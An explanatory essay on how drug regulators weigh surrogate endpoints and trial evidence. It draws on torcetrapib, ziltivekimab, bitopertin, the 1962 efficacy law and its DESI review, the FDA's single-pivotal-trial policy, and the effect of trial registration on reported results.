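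Pfizer had almost no choice but to follow the committee's recommendation, though the decision was formally its own. To continue, it would have had to ask more than 100 investigators to keep giving their patients a drug that its own independent experts considered deadly, and the FDA could have halted the trial anyway. The Pharma Letter's *US drug industry faces business model threat* reports that Peter Pitts, who ran a think-tank sympathetic to the industry, praised the decision as a "principled choice", which gives Pfizer a little too much credit.

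### How large the harm was

Barter and colleagues report the harm as hazard ratios. A hazard is the rate at which patients who have not yet had an event go on to have one. The hazard ratio is the rate in the treated group divided by the rate in the comparison group, so 1 means no difference and 0.8 means a rate 20% lower on the drug. In ILLUMINATE the hazard ratio was 1.25 for major cardiovascular events and 1.58 for death from any cause, meaning the rates were 25% and 58% higher on the drug.

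Chance affects the result of any trial, so researchers report a 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data. If they ran many trials and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. For deaths in ILLUMINATE, the interval ran from 1.14 to 2.19, so torcetrapib could have raised the death rate by as little as 14% or more than doubled it. The 58% estimate may also be somewhat too high, because a committee is most likely to stop a trial when chance has made the gap look larger than it is.

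Nobody has established why the patients died. Torcetrapib raised levels of aldosterone, a hormone that increases blood pressure, which suggests a side effect unrelated to CETP. However, the death rate was lower among patients whose blood pressure rose more, according to the American College of Cardiology's *ILLUMINATE Presented at AHA 2007* (2010). Barter and colleagues could not rule out that blocking CETP was itself harmful.

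Evacetrapib, a later drug from Eli Lilly, also blocks CETP and improved patients' cholesterol. *Evacetrapib and Cardiovascular Outcomes in High-Risk Vascular Disease* (Lincoff, Nicholls and colleagues) reports that 12.9% of patients on the drug had a primary endpoint event, compared with 12.8% on placebo. Because evacetrapib improved cholesterol without raising or lowering the rate of events, it is less likely that torcetrapib failed only because of its side effects.

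### Ziltivekimab and the ZEUS trial

Ziltivekimab targets inflammation, which helps plaques form and rupture. It is an antibody that blocks interleukin-6 (IL-6), a protein that immune cells use to promote inflammation. Doctors can track its effect with a blood test for C-reactive protein (CRP), which rises when the body is inflamed. Genetic studies had linked IL-6 to heart disease, and in an earlier trial, CANTOS, a drug that blocked a related protein had reduced cardiovascular events.

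In Phase II, ziltivekimab lowered CRP and several other markers. Ten days before the Phase III result, the American College of Cardiology's *IL-6 as a Predictor of CV Risk Assessment* (2026) pointed out that these trials were short and measured biomarkers, and that better biomarkers do not guarantee fewer cardiovascular events. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reported that one group of analysts put the odds of a meaningful benefit at 55% and another estimated peak sales at about $3 billion a year.

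The Phase III trial, ZEUS, enrolled people with cardiovascular disease, chronic kidney disease and raised CRP at 757 sites in 38 countries, and gave them a monthly injection of either ziltivekimab or placebo. The primary endpoint was the first heart attack, stroke or cardiovascular death. Novo Nordisk (2026) announced on 31 July that the drug had lowered the markers as expected but had not reduced these events. The New England Journal of Medicine published the full results on 7 November, and *ZEUS* (Campbell, 2026) summarises them.

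| Outcome in ZEUS | Ziltivekimab (3,184 patients) | Placebo (3,192 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attack, stroke or cardiovascular death | 17.6% | 17.7% |
| Death from any cause | 16.9% | 17.0% |
| Serious infection | 20.4% | 17.9% |
| Serious blood clot in a vein | 1.6% | 0.6% |

After two years, IL-6 had fallen by 76 percentage points more on ziltivekimab than on placebo, and CRP by 64 points more. Yet 561 patients on ziltivekimab had a primary endpoint event, against 565 on placebo. The hazard ratio was 0.99, with an interval from 0.88 to 1.11, so the true effect could plausibly be anything from a 12% reduction in events to an 11% increase. A large benefit is very unlikely, but a reduction of 5% or even 10% is still possible. A trial would need many more patients to detect it reliably.

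Paul Ridker, the first author of the published results, has suggested that the drug may work in other patients, or that researchers should target an earlier step in the chain of inflammation. The ZEUS patients were about ten years older than those in CANTOS and more often had kidney disease, diabetes and heart failure. The investigators also note that the genetic evidence is most consistent for the receptor that IL-6 attaches to, whereas ziltivekimab blocks IL-6 itself. Any of these explanations could be right, and they are reasons to run another trial, but the drug still missed its primary endpoint in ZEUS.

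Two other large trials of ziltivekimab were already under way when ZEUS failed. HERMES is testing it in people with heart failure, and ARTEMIS is testing it in people who have just had a heart attack. Novo Nordisk is continuing both and expects results in the first half of 2027. The analysts who had given ZEUS a 55% chance of success now think both will probably fail.

### If blood tests had decided

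Torcetrapib was an excellent drug judged by cholesterol alone, and a further analysis of ILLUMINATE found that it also improved blood sugar control. In an editorial on that analysis, the cardiologist Stephen Wiviott wrote that on these measures it "seems like a drug that should be widely prescribed" (quoted in Healio, 2011).

Pfizer hoped to get torcetrapib approved in 2007, but the ILLUMINATE trial was due to run until 2009. If the company had not started the trial so early, doctors might have been prescribing the drug before anyone had counted enough deaths to detect the harm. The trial recorded an increase in mortality of 0.4 percentage points over a median of 550 days, according to *Improving Assessment of Drug Safety Through Proteomics*. Among a million similar patients, that would mean about 4,000 extra deaths in a year and a half, though the confidence interval runs from roughly 1,000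 to 8,000.

Doctors would have struggled to notice the extra deaths. At the death rates in ILLUMINATE, about 1.4 of a doctor's 200 such patients would die in that time without torcetrapib, and about 2.2 with it. Heart patients die fairly often, so no doctor could tell that the drug had caused one more death.

Still, approval in 2007 was not certain, because cholesterol was not the only surrogate. Pfizer was also running trials that used ultrasound to measure the thickness of the artery walls in patients' necks, which indicates how much plaque they have. In two of these trials, with 900 and 752 patients, torcetrapib did not slow the thickening. The FDA would also have known about the rise in blood pressure, which is a surrogate for heart attacks and strokes. Its decision would have depended on which of these conflicting measurements it trusted, and none of them would have revealed the extra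 deaths.

Some researchers are looking for markers that could predict this kind of harm. *Forecasting off-target drug toxicity using proteomic and genetic data* uses blood samples from 494 ILLUMINATE patients, half of whom later died or had a cardiovascular event, to study whether changes in blood proteins could serve as such markers. This is easier than predicting harm from a new drug, because the researchers already knew that torcetrapib was dangerous.

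Ziltivekimab would have done less damage. Overall mortality was the same in both groups, but patients on the drug had about 25 more serious infections and about 10 more serious clots per 1,000 treated. The investigators are not sure that the drug caused the clots. Patients would have taken monthly injections and faced those risks for no detectable benefit. But approval based on CRP alone was never very likely, because CRP has a much weaker record than LDL of predicting whether a heart drug works.

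A third heart drug, pelacarsen, failed in a similar way in 2026. It lowers lipoprotein(a), an LDL-like particle that genetic studies have long identified as a cause of heart disease. It reduced levels by an average of 78%, according to the American Heart Association's *Lp(a) HORIZON trial* (2026). But it did not significantly reduce cardiovascular events among 8,323 patients, as Campbell (2026) reports in *Lp(a)HORIZON, Oral PCSK9s, and 2027 Lipid Trials, with Kausik Ray*. Genetic evidence improves a drug's odds in trials, but torcetrapib, ziltivekimab and pelacarsen all had it and still failed.

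### When a blood test is good enough

These failures are famous partly because they were surprising, so they don't show how often surrogates mislead. LDL cholesterol in particular has predicted outcomes well. Statins and several drugs that work differently all lower it and prevent heart attacks. Evolocumab, an injected antibody that lowers LDL by blocking a protein called PCSK9, reduced major cardiovascular events even in people who had never had a heart attack or stroke, according to the American College of Cardiology's *VESALIUS-CV* (2025).

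Surrogates also allow approval years sooner. In July 2026 the FDA approved enlicitide, a Merck pill that blocks the same protein as evolocumab. In its main trial of 2,904 patients, it lowered LDL by 56% compared with placebo after 24 weeks (McNulty, 2026, *FDA approves Lipfendra, first oral PCSK9 inhibitor*). The trial testing whether it prevents heart attacks and deaths has more than 14,500 participants and is still running (HCPLive, 2026). ZEUS took almost five years from its first patient to its result.

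If the drug works, patients can die during those years for lack of it. Suppose a pill prevents a quarter of heart attacks among a million patients with a yearly risk of 2%. In each year spent waiting for an outcome trial, those patients have 5,000 heart attacks that the pill would have prevented. Requiring hard endpoints protects patients from drugs like torcetrapib, but it also delays their access to effective drugs.

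Even LDL is not reliable for every drug, though. Torcetrapib lowered it by a quarter. Niacin, a vitamin that doctors once prescribed widely for cholesterol, also lowers LDL but failed to reduce cardiovascular disease or deaths in two large trials of patients already taking statins, according to *Evidence-based goals in LDL-C reduction*. The difficulty is that a drug does more than change the marker. As a simple approximation:

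overall hazard ratio = hazard ratio expected from the change in the marker × hazard ratio from everything else the drug does.

If the fall in LDL on torcetrapib should have prevented one event in ten, the expected hazard ratio was 0.90. The actual ratio was 1.25, so the drug's other effects would have multiplied the event rate by 1.25 / 0.90, or about 1.4. A cholesterol test reflects only the effect of lower LDL. It predicts outcomes well when the drug's other effects barely change the event rate, and the best evidence for that is an outcome trial of another drug that works in the same way.

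Enlicitide has that support from evolocumab, while torcetrapib was the first drug of its kind and had none. The approval of enlicitide based on LDL is therefore much less risky than approving torcetrapib based on cholesterol would have been. But enlicitide is a different molecule from evolocumab and could have side effects of its own. If it slightly raises the risk of death, as torcetrapib did, the outcome trial will probably be the first to detect it, and by then many patients will already be taking the pill.

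## The 1962 efficacy law and the regulator's decision

Since 1962, American law has required sponsors to prove that a new drug works. Before then, a company with a drug like torcetrapib would have had to show that the drug was safe, but could have left doctors to judge whether it prevented heart attacks.

### How Congress came to require proof

Until 1938, American companies could sell a new drug without government permission. In 1937, an antibacterial medicine dissolved in a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people. The next year, Congress required companies to submit evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. An application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the FDA objected.

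The 1962 law also followed a disaster. Thalidomide, a sedative that many women took for morning sickness, caused severe deformities in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry for years, and the scandal won his bill the support it had lacked. President Kennedy signed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments on 10 October 1962. After that, a sponsor needed FDA approval before selling a drug, and the FDA could approve it only on "substantial evidence" that it worked. Thalidomide was an odd argument for requiring proof that drugs work, since its problem was safety and an FDA reviewer had already kept it off the American market under the old law.

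The law defines substantial evidence as evidence from "adequate and well-controlled investigations" by qualified experts. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), FDA regulations require such an investigation to separate the drug's effect from spontaneous changes in the disease, the placebo effect and biased observation. Because "investigations" is plural, the FDA for decades normally asked for two.

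### Judging the drugs already on sale

The new standard also applied to drugs that the FDA had cleared for safety alone. More than 9,000 applications took effect between 1938 and 1962, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Weinberger v. Hynson, Wescott & Dunning, Inc.* (1973). About 4,000 of those drugs were still on the market, along with thousands of copies whose makers had never applied.

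The FDA asked the National Academy of Sciences, which advises the American government, to make a first assessment. The assessment, called the Drug Efficacy Study, began in April 1966 and employed 180 specialists in 30 panels, each covering a type of drug, according to the National Academies' *The Drug Efficacy Study 1966-1969* (2013). The panels used evidence from the sponsors, the FDA's files and any publications the panellists knew of. They judged each claim separately, so a drug sold for four diseases received four ratings. The ratings ranged from "effective" through "probably effective" and "possibly effective" to "ineffective".

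The FDA gave companies 60 days to send their best evidence, including five to ten key publications and any useful unpublished data, according to the order reproduced in the National Academy of Sciences' *Federal Register Announcement of 9 July, 1966*. Nobody could run a new trial in that time, so the panels had to judge existing evidence.

Much of the evidence was poor. *Cardiovascular Drugs*, an editorial about the two panels that reviewed some 300 heart and circulation products, describes many claims with only weak support and several categories of drug that nobody had tested in a controlled trial.

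The review covered about 3,400 products with more than 16,000 claims, according to FDA figures published by Karst (2016) in *A New and Improved (Updated) List of Pending DESI Program Proceedings*. By 1984 the FDA had found about 2,225 of the products effective for at least one use and 1,051 effective for none, with 167 still undecided. Nearly a third of the products with a decision had failed. The products that passed may also have lost many of their claims, since the average product had almost five and needed only one to be upheld.

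The verdicts also applied to copies of the reviewed products, and the FDA estimated that each product had five copies on average. If that average held for the products that failed, about 6,300 products should have left the market.

### Why removal took so long

Many of the drugs did not leave the market quickly. Panalba, an antibiotic combination, was one of the Upjohn Company's most popular products. When the FDA tried to remove it after the panels judged it unfavorably, Upjohn sued in its home town of Kalamazoo, as Mintz (1969) reported in Science. The FDA's commissioner had already predicted a long legal fight. Upjohn lost the following year.

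Any company whose drug failed could ask for a hearing. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Weinberger v. Bentex Pharmaceuticals, Inc.* mentions a possible 1,000 to 3,500 hearings, each probably lasting weeks. Holding 3,500 two-week hearings one after another would take about 135 years. The FDA therefore refused a hearing to companies that could not point to a well-controlled trial, and the Supreme Court accepted this approach in 1973.

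Even so, the work is not finished. The FDA's *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)* lists a final decision from May 2026 on pills that combine oestrogen with a male hormone, in a case that dates from 1976. Five cases remain open, including those on amphetamines for obesity and long-acting nitroglycerin tablets. The FDA lets companies keep selling these drugs until it decides. According to Karst's figures, the cases open in 2016 covered slightly fewer than 250 product listings, only about 50 of them for FDA-approved products.

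The delays show why it matters whether a test comes before or after a product goes on sale. A company waiting for approval loses money every month and wants to satisfy the regulator quickly, but once the product is on sale, the company benefits from each appeal against removal because it keeps earning money in the meantime.

### The study as an experiment

The Drug Efficacy Study comes closest to an experiment on adding an outside test of efficacy. Companies had developed and sold the drugs when the law required only evidence of safety, and the FDA then applied a stricter standard to the same products. The result suggests that without such a requirement, companies will sell, and doctors will prescribe, many products that lack good evidence of efficacy. Some of the products that failed the review had been on the market for more than twenty years.

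However, a product that failed for lack of evidence may still have worked, because companies had not needed controlled trials before 1962 and many had never run them. The panels could also make the opposite mistake and pass a drug that did not work. In a separate review of nonprescription medicines, another FDA panel looked at fourteen studies of the decongestant phenylephrine, most of them funded by its manufacturer. Asimov Press' *Why the FDA Is Slow to Remove Drugs* reports that only a few of the studies had found any benefit. The panel passed phenylephrine anyway, and the FDA did not announce plans to withdraw its approval of the oral form until November 2024, about fifty years later.

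The estimated share of useless drugs depends heavily on how often the panels made each of these two errors. About 68% of the products with a decision passed, which either of these invented examples could produce. If the panels were strict and passed 75% of the drugs that worked and 10% of those that did not, about 11% of the products were useless. If they were lenient and passed 95% and 30%, about 42% were useless.

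The review also had no comparison group, and the panels saw only drugs that were still on the market. More than half of the drugs cleared since 1938 had already left it. Some had presumably sold badly because they didn't work, so doctors and patients had already screened out some ineffective drugs without the regulator.

The study's biggest limitation is that companies had developed these drugs before they knew they would have to meet an efficacy standard. It therefore measures the standard's effect on existing products, but not how many candidates companies abandon early because they know they will have to meet the standard later.

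### What the FDA does with an application

Today the FDA's review starts long before the sponsor applies for approval. The agency comments on trial plans and meets sponsors at set points, including the end of Phase II, when sponsors are designing their pivotal trials. The application contains individual patients' records as well as the sponsor's analysis. FDA statisticians repeat the main calculations from these records and try alternative analyses, and inspectors can compare the submitted data with the hospitals' records.

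Access to patient records lets the FDA check whether a drug's apparent benefit depends on how the sponsor analyzed the trial. Suppose a trial has 100 patients on a drug and 100 on placebo. Twenty of those on the drug quit because of side effects, and 48 of the remaining 80 improve. On placebo, nobody quits and 50 improve. A sponsor that leaves out the patients who quit can report improvement in 60% of patients on the drug, against 50% on placebo. If the FDA counts those patients as not having improved, the drug's rate falls to 48% and the apparent benefit disappears. The sponsor can still argue for its own method, but the FDA can use the records to test others.

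In difficult cases the FDA can ask a committee of outside experts to discuss the evidence in public and vote, though it does not have to follow their advice. Steinbrook (2026) writes in *Outrage of the Month*, a column for the consumer group Public Citizen, that the agency has recently avoided such meetings.

If the FDA does not approve a drug, it sends the sponsor a complete response letter, which lists the problems it found and often ways to address them. The sponsor can then give up, or apply again after running another trial or correcting the problems. A refusal is therefore often a delay, which a large company can usually withstand more easily than a small company with a single drug.

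For many years the FDA kept these letters confidential, so the public usually heard about a refusal only from the sponsor. Peter Lurie and colleagues at the FDA compared 61 letters from 2008 to 2013 with the companies' press releases, and published the results in the BMJ in 2015. The companies issued no press release for 11 of the letters, and for another 13 the press release contained none of the FDA's statements. Overall, the press releases included 93 of the 687 statements in the letters, or 14%. Seven letters reported higher death rates among patients who took the drug, and only one of the seven companies mentioned this.

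Companies have a reason to leave out bad news, since a refusal can ruin their share price. But the study also shows that the sponsors' accounts had no effect on the FDA's decisions, because the agency had the data and had already decided. The companies could, however, mislead investors, doctors and patients. In July 2025 the FDA published about 200 past letters, mostly for drugs it had since approved. In September it added 89 more and promised to release new letters promptly.

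### Candidates that never reach the regulator

The regulator refuses fewer than one application in ten, but it can still be the reason sponsors stop many drugs earlier. A sponsor continues only if the chance of approval multiplied by the value of an approved drug is greater than the cost of the remaining trials. Suppose a company has two drugs that have finished Phase II, each worth $600 million if approved, and the remaining trials would cost $100 million per drug. One has a 30% chance of approval, so it is worth 0.3 × $600 million = $180 million before costs, and the company continues. The other has a 10% chance and is worth $60 million, so the company stops developing it. The attrition figures would count this as the sponsor's decision, but if the law required only safety, the company might have sold both drugs immediately.

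A low refusal rate is weak evidence that a regulator is lenient, because the rate depends more on how predictable the regulator is than on how strict it is. If sponsors could predict the FDA's decisions perfectly, they would never submit an application that was going to fail, so even a very strict FDA would refuse nothing. Refusals happen mainly when sponsors misjudge the FDA or decide that a small chance of approval is worth the cost of applying.

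This reasoning is convincing, but there is limited direct evidence that it explains many stops. The historian Oram describes one case in which the 1962 law helped to end a line of research without any refusal by the regulator. In the 1950s and 1960s, psychiatrists in the United States studied LSD as an aid to psychotherapy. Oram argues that the difficulty of proving efficacy contributed to the decline of this research as much as the controversy over recreational use, which is the usual explanation. Controlled trials suited the treatment badly, because LSD was one part of a complex treatment and patients could almost always tell whether they had taken it or a placebo.

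The number of new drugs also fell sharply. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the efficacy law had more than halved the number reaching the American market each year. Sponsors could have abandoned drugs they expected to fail the new test, but higher costs could also have caused the fall, and the decline had begun before 1962. The fall alone is not enough to determine how much of the law's effect came from abandoning useless drugs and how much from abandoning good ones.

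The Drug Efficacy Study provides indirect evidence that the 1962 law leads companies to stop drugs before review. Under the old law, companies kept selling products that could not meet the efficacy standard, whereas now they rarely apply for approval of a drug that clearly failed its pivotal trials. Other things have changed since the 1960s, though. Insurers and health services now often want evidence before they pay for a drug, so a company might have trouble selling one that failed a large trial even if the FDA allowed it. The 1962 law probably accounts for a substantial share of the stops before review, but nobody has measured that share.

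### One pivotal trial or two

In 1997 Congress allowed the FDA to approve a drug based on one pivotal trial plus "confirmatory evidence", which can include laboratory work on how the drug acts, results in a related disease, animal studies or trials of similar drugs. The FDA has often approved drugs this way, especially cancer drugs. In February 2026 its commissioner, Martin Makary, and Vinay Prasad, who ran its centre for vaccines and other biological products, made this the default and announced the change in the New England Journal of Medicine (Prasad and Makary, 2026, *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*).

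The case for two trials is mainly statistical. A useless drug that reaches the usual 5% threshold by luck is as likely to look harmful as helpful, so the chance of a false benefit is 2.5%, or 1 in 40. If the FDA requires two successful trials, a useless drug has to be lucky twice:

1/40 × 1/40 = 1/1,600.

The second trial also eliminates some drugs that work. If each trial has a power of 90%, a drug that works passes both only 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time. Which rule is better depends heavily on how many of the candidates work. Previous estimates from Citeline's data suggested that about 74% of the drugs entering Phase III do. The table compares 1,000 drugs from a group with that rate with a group in which only 10% work.

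| Out of 1,000 candidates | 74% work | 10% work |
|---|---|---|
| Working drugs that pass one trial | 666 | 90 |
| Useless drugs that pass one trial | 6.5 | 22.5 |
| Working drugs that pass two trials | 599 | 81 |
| Useless drugs that pass two trials | 0.2 | 0.6 |

With the stronger candidates, dropping the second trial lets through 67 more working drugs and only about 6 more useless ones. That seems worthwhile, especially since Prasad and Makary estimate that a pivotal trial costs $30 million to $150 million. With the weaker candidates, dropping the second trial lets through 9 more working drugs and 22 more useless ones, and a fifth of the drugs that pass do not work.

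Prasad and Makary argue that modern sponsors rarely test drugs as unpromising as the second group, because they know much more biology than companies did in the 1960s. Their example is imatinib, a leukaemia drug that the FDA approved in 2001 based on blood counts. It worked so well that the fall in deaths later showed up in national cancer statistics. But torcetrapib, ziltivekimab and pelacarsen failed despite the good biology behind them, and a plausible mechanism is much weaker evidence than a second successful trial.

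Prasad and Makary have a stronger argument when they point out that two bad trials can be worse than one good trial. The figure of 1 in 1,600 applies only when chance is the sole source of error and the trials are independent. If both compare the drug with an outdated treatment, or both measure the wrong thing, the second will repeat the mistake of the first. Torcetrapib, for example, would have passed two trials that measured only cholesterol.

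A single trial can also match two trials statistically if it is large enough and has a stricter threshold. Robert Califf, a former FDA commissioner, said many of the heart trials he had worked on essentially did this. He also said over half of approvals already relied on one trial with supporting evidence (Al-Faruque, 2026, *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*). The new default may therefore change less than the announcement suggested.

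Much of the criticism was about how the FDA had made the change. Peter Pitts, the former FDA official who praised Pfizer for stopping torcetrapib, asked whether the two men had consulted anyone and why they had not published draft guidance at the same time. Richard Pazdur, who briefly ran the FDA's drug centre, said the policy was one of his reasons for leaving in 2025. Steinbrook questioned whether an opinion article in a journal would still matter after its authors had left.

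The FDA published a revised draft of *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026) in June, so the policy is now supported by draft guidance as well as an article. Two days later, Arnold & Porter described Makary and Prasad as former officials. The FDA took comments until 22 September, and the final version will replace guidance from 1998.

Under the draft, a single trial has to be especially persuasive, and more so when the confirmatory evidence is weak. The FDA also proposes to adjust the statistical threshold. The usual 1 in 40 may not be strict enough for a drug that was unlikely to work in the first place, while strong evidence from elsewhere could justify a looser threshold. This fits the arithmetic in the table, but it leaves more to the judgement of the FDA's staff, who have to estimate a drug's chances before they see the trial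 result. Sponsors may find a fixed rule easier to predict.

The FDA's decisions were already hard to predict. By Steinbrook's count, the agency refused rare-disease drugs or their applications about 20 times in the eight months to March 2026. That same month, it approved leucovorin for a rare brain condition without a clinical trial, relying on published case reports and its own literature review. If the FDA is lenient with one drug and strict with the next, sponsors cannot tell which candidates to abandon early.

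### Bitopertin and the cost of refusal

One of the refused drugs was bitopertin, from the American company Disc Medicine. It treats erythropoietic protoporphyria (EPP), a rare inherited disease in which a substance called PPIX builds up in the body and reacts to light. Even brief sun exposure can cause excruciating pain, and many patients go out only at night or in protective clothing. The only FDA-approved treatment is an implant that stimulates the skin to make pigment. Bitopertin is a pill that makes the body produce less PPIX.

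Disc Medicine's *Disc Reports Topline Results from Phase 2 AURORA Study of Bitopertin* (2024) describes a double-blind trial in which 75 adults took one of two doses or a placebo for 17 weeks.

| Result in AURORA | Placebo | 20 mg | 60 mg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in PPIX | +8.0% | −21.6% | −40.7% |
| Hours in sunlight on pain-free days | 133.9 | 175.1 | 153.1 |
| Patients with a reaction to light | 46% | 19% | 12% |

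PPIX fell clearly on both doses, and patients on the higher dose had painful reactions significantly less often. But the differences in time in sunlight were not statistically significant. The higher dose reduced PPIX by nearly twice as much as the lower dose, yet patients taking it spent less time in the sun. With about 25 patients in each group, this could easily have been chance.

Disc asked for accelerated approval, which lets the FDA approve a drug for a serious disease based on a surrogate endpoint that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit. Disc used PPIX as the surrogate. The FDA refused on 13 February 2026. According to Disc Medicine (2026), the FDA accepted that bitopertin lowered PPIX and that the biology was plausible, but found no association between the fall in PPIX and time in sunlight. The agency wanted to see results from the Phase III trial, APOLLO, which was already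 under way. Disc's press release was franker than most of those in Lurie's study, though its opening summary mentioned the FDA's favourable findings and only the main text mentioned the lack of association.

BioCentury's *Disc setback deepens questions about FDA’s accelerated approval commitment* (2026) described the refusal as part of a pattern of decisions against rare-disease drugs supported by biomarker evidence, despite the FDA leadership's promises of flexibility. The decision to approve enlicitide but not Disc's drug is easier to defend, because LDL, unlike PPIX, had a record of predicting outcomes.

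APOLLO then succeeded. It randomly assigned 183 patients aged 12 or over to bitopertin or placebo for six months (Smith 2026, *Bitopertin Meets All Endpoints in Phase 3 APOLLO Trial for EPP*). Bitopertin lowered PPIX by 41.4% compared with placebo. In the sixth month, patients on bitopertin spent 12.2 more hours in light without pain than those on placebo, and they had fewer reactions over the whole trial. Half of the patients on bitopertin had mild or moderate dizziness at some point. This may have led some patients to guess that they had the real drug and to go outside more, so the gain in hours is less certain than the fall in PPIX. Still, a gain this large would arise by chance in only about one in a thousand trials of a useless drug.

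Disc plans to apply again by the end of 2026, and Smith reports that the company expects a decision by mid-2027. The refusal would then delay the drug by about 16 months. If patients could have started in February 2026 and gained 12.2 pain-free hours outdoors every month, each would lose about 195 of those hours. This is an upper estimate, because a launch takes time and the benefit may take months to develop. Disc had about $791 million and could wait, but the same refusal might have bankrupted a smaller company and ended the development of a drug that worked.

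The FDA did not know in February that APOLLO would succeed. Only about 55% of programmes pass Phase III, and bitopertin's mixed results gave no strong reason to expect much better odds. Early approval might also have damaged the trial, which was enrolling patients until March, because few people would accept a 50% chance of six months on placebo if their doctor could prescribe the drug.

For these patients alone, early approval might still have been the better choice. The worst likely outcome was a year or so of dizziness from a useless pill, whereas the worst outcome with torcetrapib was death. But the FDA also has to consider sponsors who are deciding how to test their next drug. If it approves drugs that improve the marker without clearly improving the outcome that matters to patients, those sponsors have less reason to measure that outcome before they apply.

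## Heart trials before and after public registration

Requiring a sponsor to measure the right outcome achieves little if the sponsor can decide after the trial which outcome counts. Before 2000, investigators in the United States could often do this without readers noticing, because there was usually no public record of what they had planned to measure. A 1997 law created ClinicalTrials.gov, a public register that opened in 2000, and investigators began to enter their trials there and name the primary outcome. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined whether large heart trials succeeded less often afterwards.

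Kaplan and Irvin looked for large randomised trials that the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), an American government funder of medical research, had supported between 1970 and 2012. They chose large trials because researchers nearly always publish them, whatever the result. A trial qualified if it tested a drug or dietary supplement in adults, had direct costs above $500,000 a year, and had a primary outcome related to heart disease, which could be a risk factor such as blood pressure, an event such as a heart attack, or death. Fifty-five trials met the criteria.

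| Result on the primary outcome | Published before 2000 | Published in 2000 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Significant benefit | 17 | 2 |
| No significant difference | 12 | 22 |
| Significant harm | 1 | 1 |
| All trials | 30 | 25 |

The share of trials showing a benefit fell from 57% to 8%. Investigators had registered all 25 of the later trials before publishing the results, and none of the earlier 30. Although there are only 55 trials, chance alone would produce a gap this large only about one time in 2,000.

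Kaplan and Irvin suspect that investigators in the earlier period often picked their primary outcome after seeing the results. Seven of the 30 earlier papers specified no primary outcome. Among the 25 later trials, 12 found a significant benefit on a heart-related outcome other than the primary one. If the investigators had been free to make those outcomes primary, 12 to 14 of the 25 trials (48% to 56%) could have reported success, which is close to the earlier rate.

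### Other reasons for the fall

About 60% of trials in both periods used a placebo, so tougher competition from other drugs does not explain why fewer of the later trials showed a benefit. The later trials did use harder endpoints. By the outcomes that Kaplan and Irvin list, 21 of the 25 later trials counted events such as heart attacks or deaths, compared with 14 of the 30 earlier ones. But among the trials that counted such events, the share showing a benefit still fell, from 7 of 14 to 1 of 21.

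Better standard treatment is a more serious possibility. David Gordon of the NHLBI told Nature that the early trials may have picked the "low-hanging fruit", because death rates from heart disease were much higher in the 1970s (Scientific American's *15-Year-Old "Transparency" Effort Seems to Curb Dubious Biomedical Findings*, a reprint of the Nature article). If 8% of patients would have a heart attack without a drug, and the drug prevents a quarter of those attacks, it spares 20 patients in every 1,000. If better care has cut the risk to 4%, the same drug spares only 10, and a trial of the same size is more likely to miss the effect. Kaplan and Irvin accept that this could explain part of the trend.

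The earlier and later trials also tested different treatments. Many of the earlier trials tested drugs for high blood pressure or high cholesterol. Five of the 25 later trials tested oestrogen, and others tested vitamin E, omega-3 fatty acids, magnesium and an antibiotic. Kaplan and Irvin reply that the FDA had approved all the treatments, but an antibiotic's approval for infections is little reason to expect it to prevent heart attacks. The five oestrogen trials may have failed for the same reason, so they should count as weaker evidence than five separate failures.

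Deaths from any cause provide a rough check, because investigators cannot redefine them. They were the primary outcome in five of the earlier trials, three of which showed a benefit, and in four of the later trials, none of which did. These numbers are small, and some of the earlier investigators could have chosen mortality because it came out well. Still, the difference suggests that the later treatments added less benefit.

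The timing also fits poorly with the registration theory. Funding for 18 of the 25 later trials began before the register opened, so their investigators probably registered most of them partway through. They may still have registered them before seeing the results, but they had not publicly committed themselves at the start.

Comparing registered and unregistered trials from the same period avoids most of these problems. *Association of cardiovascular trial registration with positive study findings* (Emdin, Odutayo and colleagues, 2015) made this comparison for 191 heart trials published around December 2012. The results were positive in 70% of the unregistered trials and 52% of the registered ones, according to The Publication Plan's *Trial registration may be associated with reduced publication bias* (2015).

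The gap was smaller when the group extended the study to 1,122 trials in all areas of medicine. In *Association between trial registration and positive study findings*, Odutayo, Emdin and colleagues (2017) report positive results in 60.9% of unregistered trials and 52.1% of registered ones. After adjustment for size, funding and design, registered trials were 13% less likely to be positive. But the reduction was almost the same whether investigators registered before the trial or after it started, which is odd if advance commitment causes the reduction. Among industry-funded trials, there was no clear difference between registered and unregistered ones. Researchers who register their trials may simply be more careful in other ways.

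*Association between trial registration and treatment effect estimates* (Dechartres, Ravaud and colleagues, 2016) compared trials that addressed the same medical question. Odds ratios were 19% more favourable to the treatment in trials not registered in advance than in those that were, with a confidence interval from 35% more favourable to 2% less. The difference is in the same direction as in the other studies but is not statistically significant.

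Registration probably contributed to the fall in successful heart trials, but gaps of 9 or 18 percentage points are far smaller than the 49-point fall that Kaplan and Irvin found. Most of that fall probably came from the treatments themselves and from better standard care.

### How a useless drug can appear to work

Choosing an outcome afterwards helps a sponsor because every extra outcome is another chance to be lucky. Suppose investigators measure a useless drug on ten independent outcomes and test each at the 5% level. Each test has a 95% chance of correctly showing nothing, so the chance of at least one significant result is:

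1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 0.40, or 40%.

This counts differences in either direction, including those that would make the drug look harmful. The chance of at least one apparent benefit is 1 − 0.975^10, or about 22%, with ten outcomes and 40% with twenty. The true chance is usually somewhat lower because real outcomes are rarely independent. For example, patients who have heart attacks are also more likely to die.

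A trial can easily have twenty possible outcomes. A painkiller trial, for example, might use three questionnaires at four points in time and report either the average score or the share of patients who improved, which gives 3 × 4 × 2 = 24 possible outcomes. If the sponsor has to name one of them in advance, the chance of a false benefit returns to 2.5%.

### What each safeguard prevents

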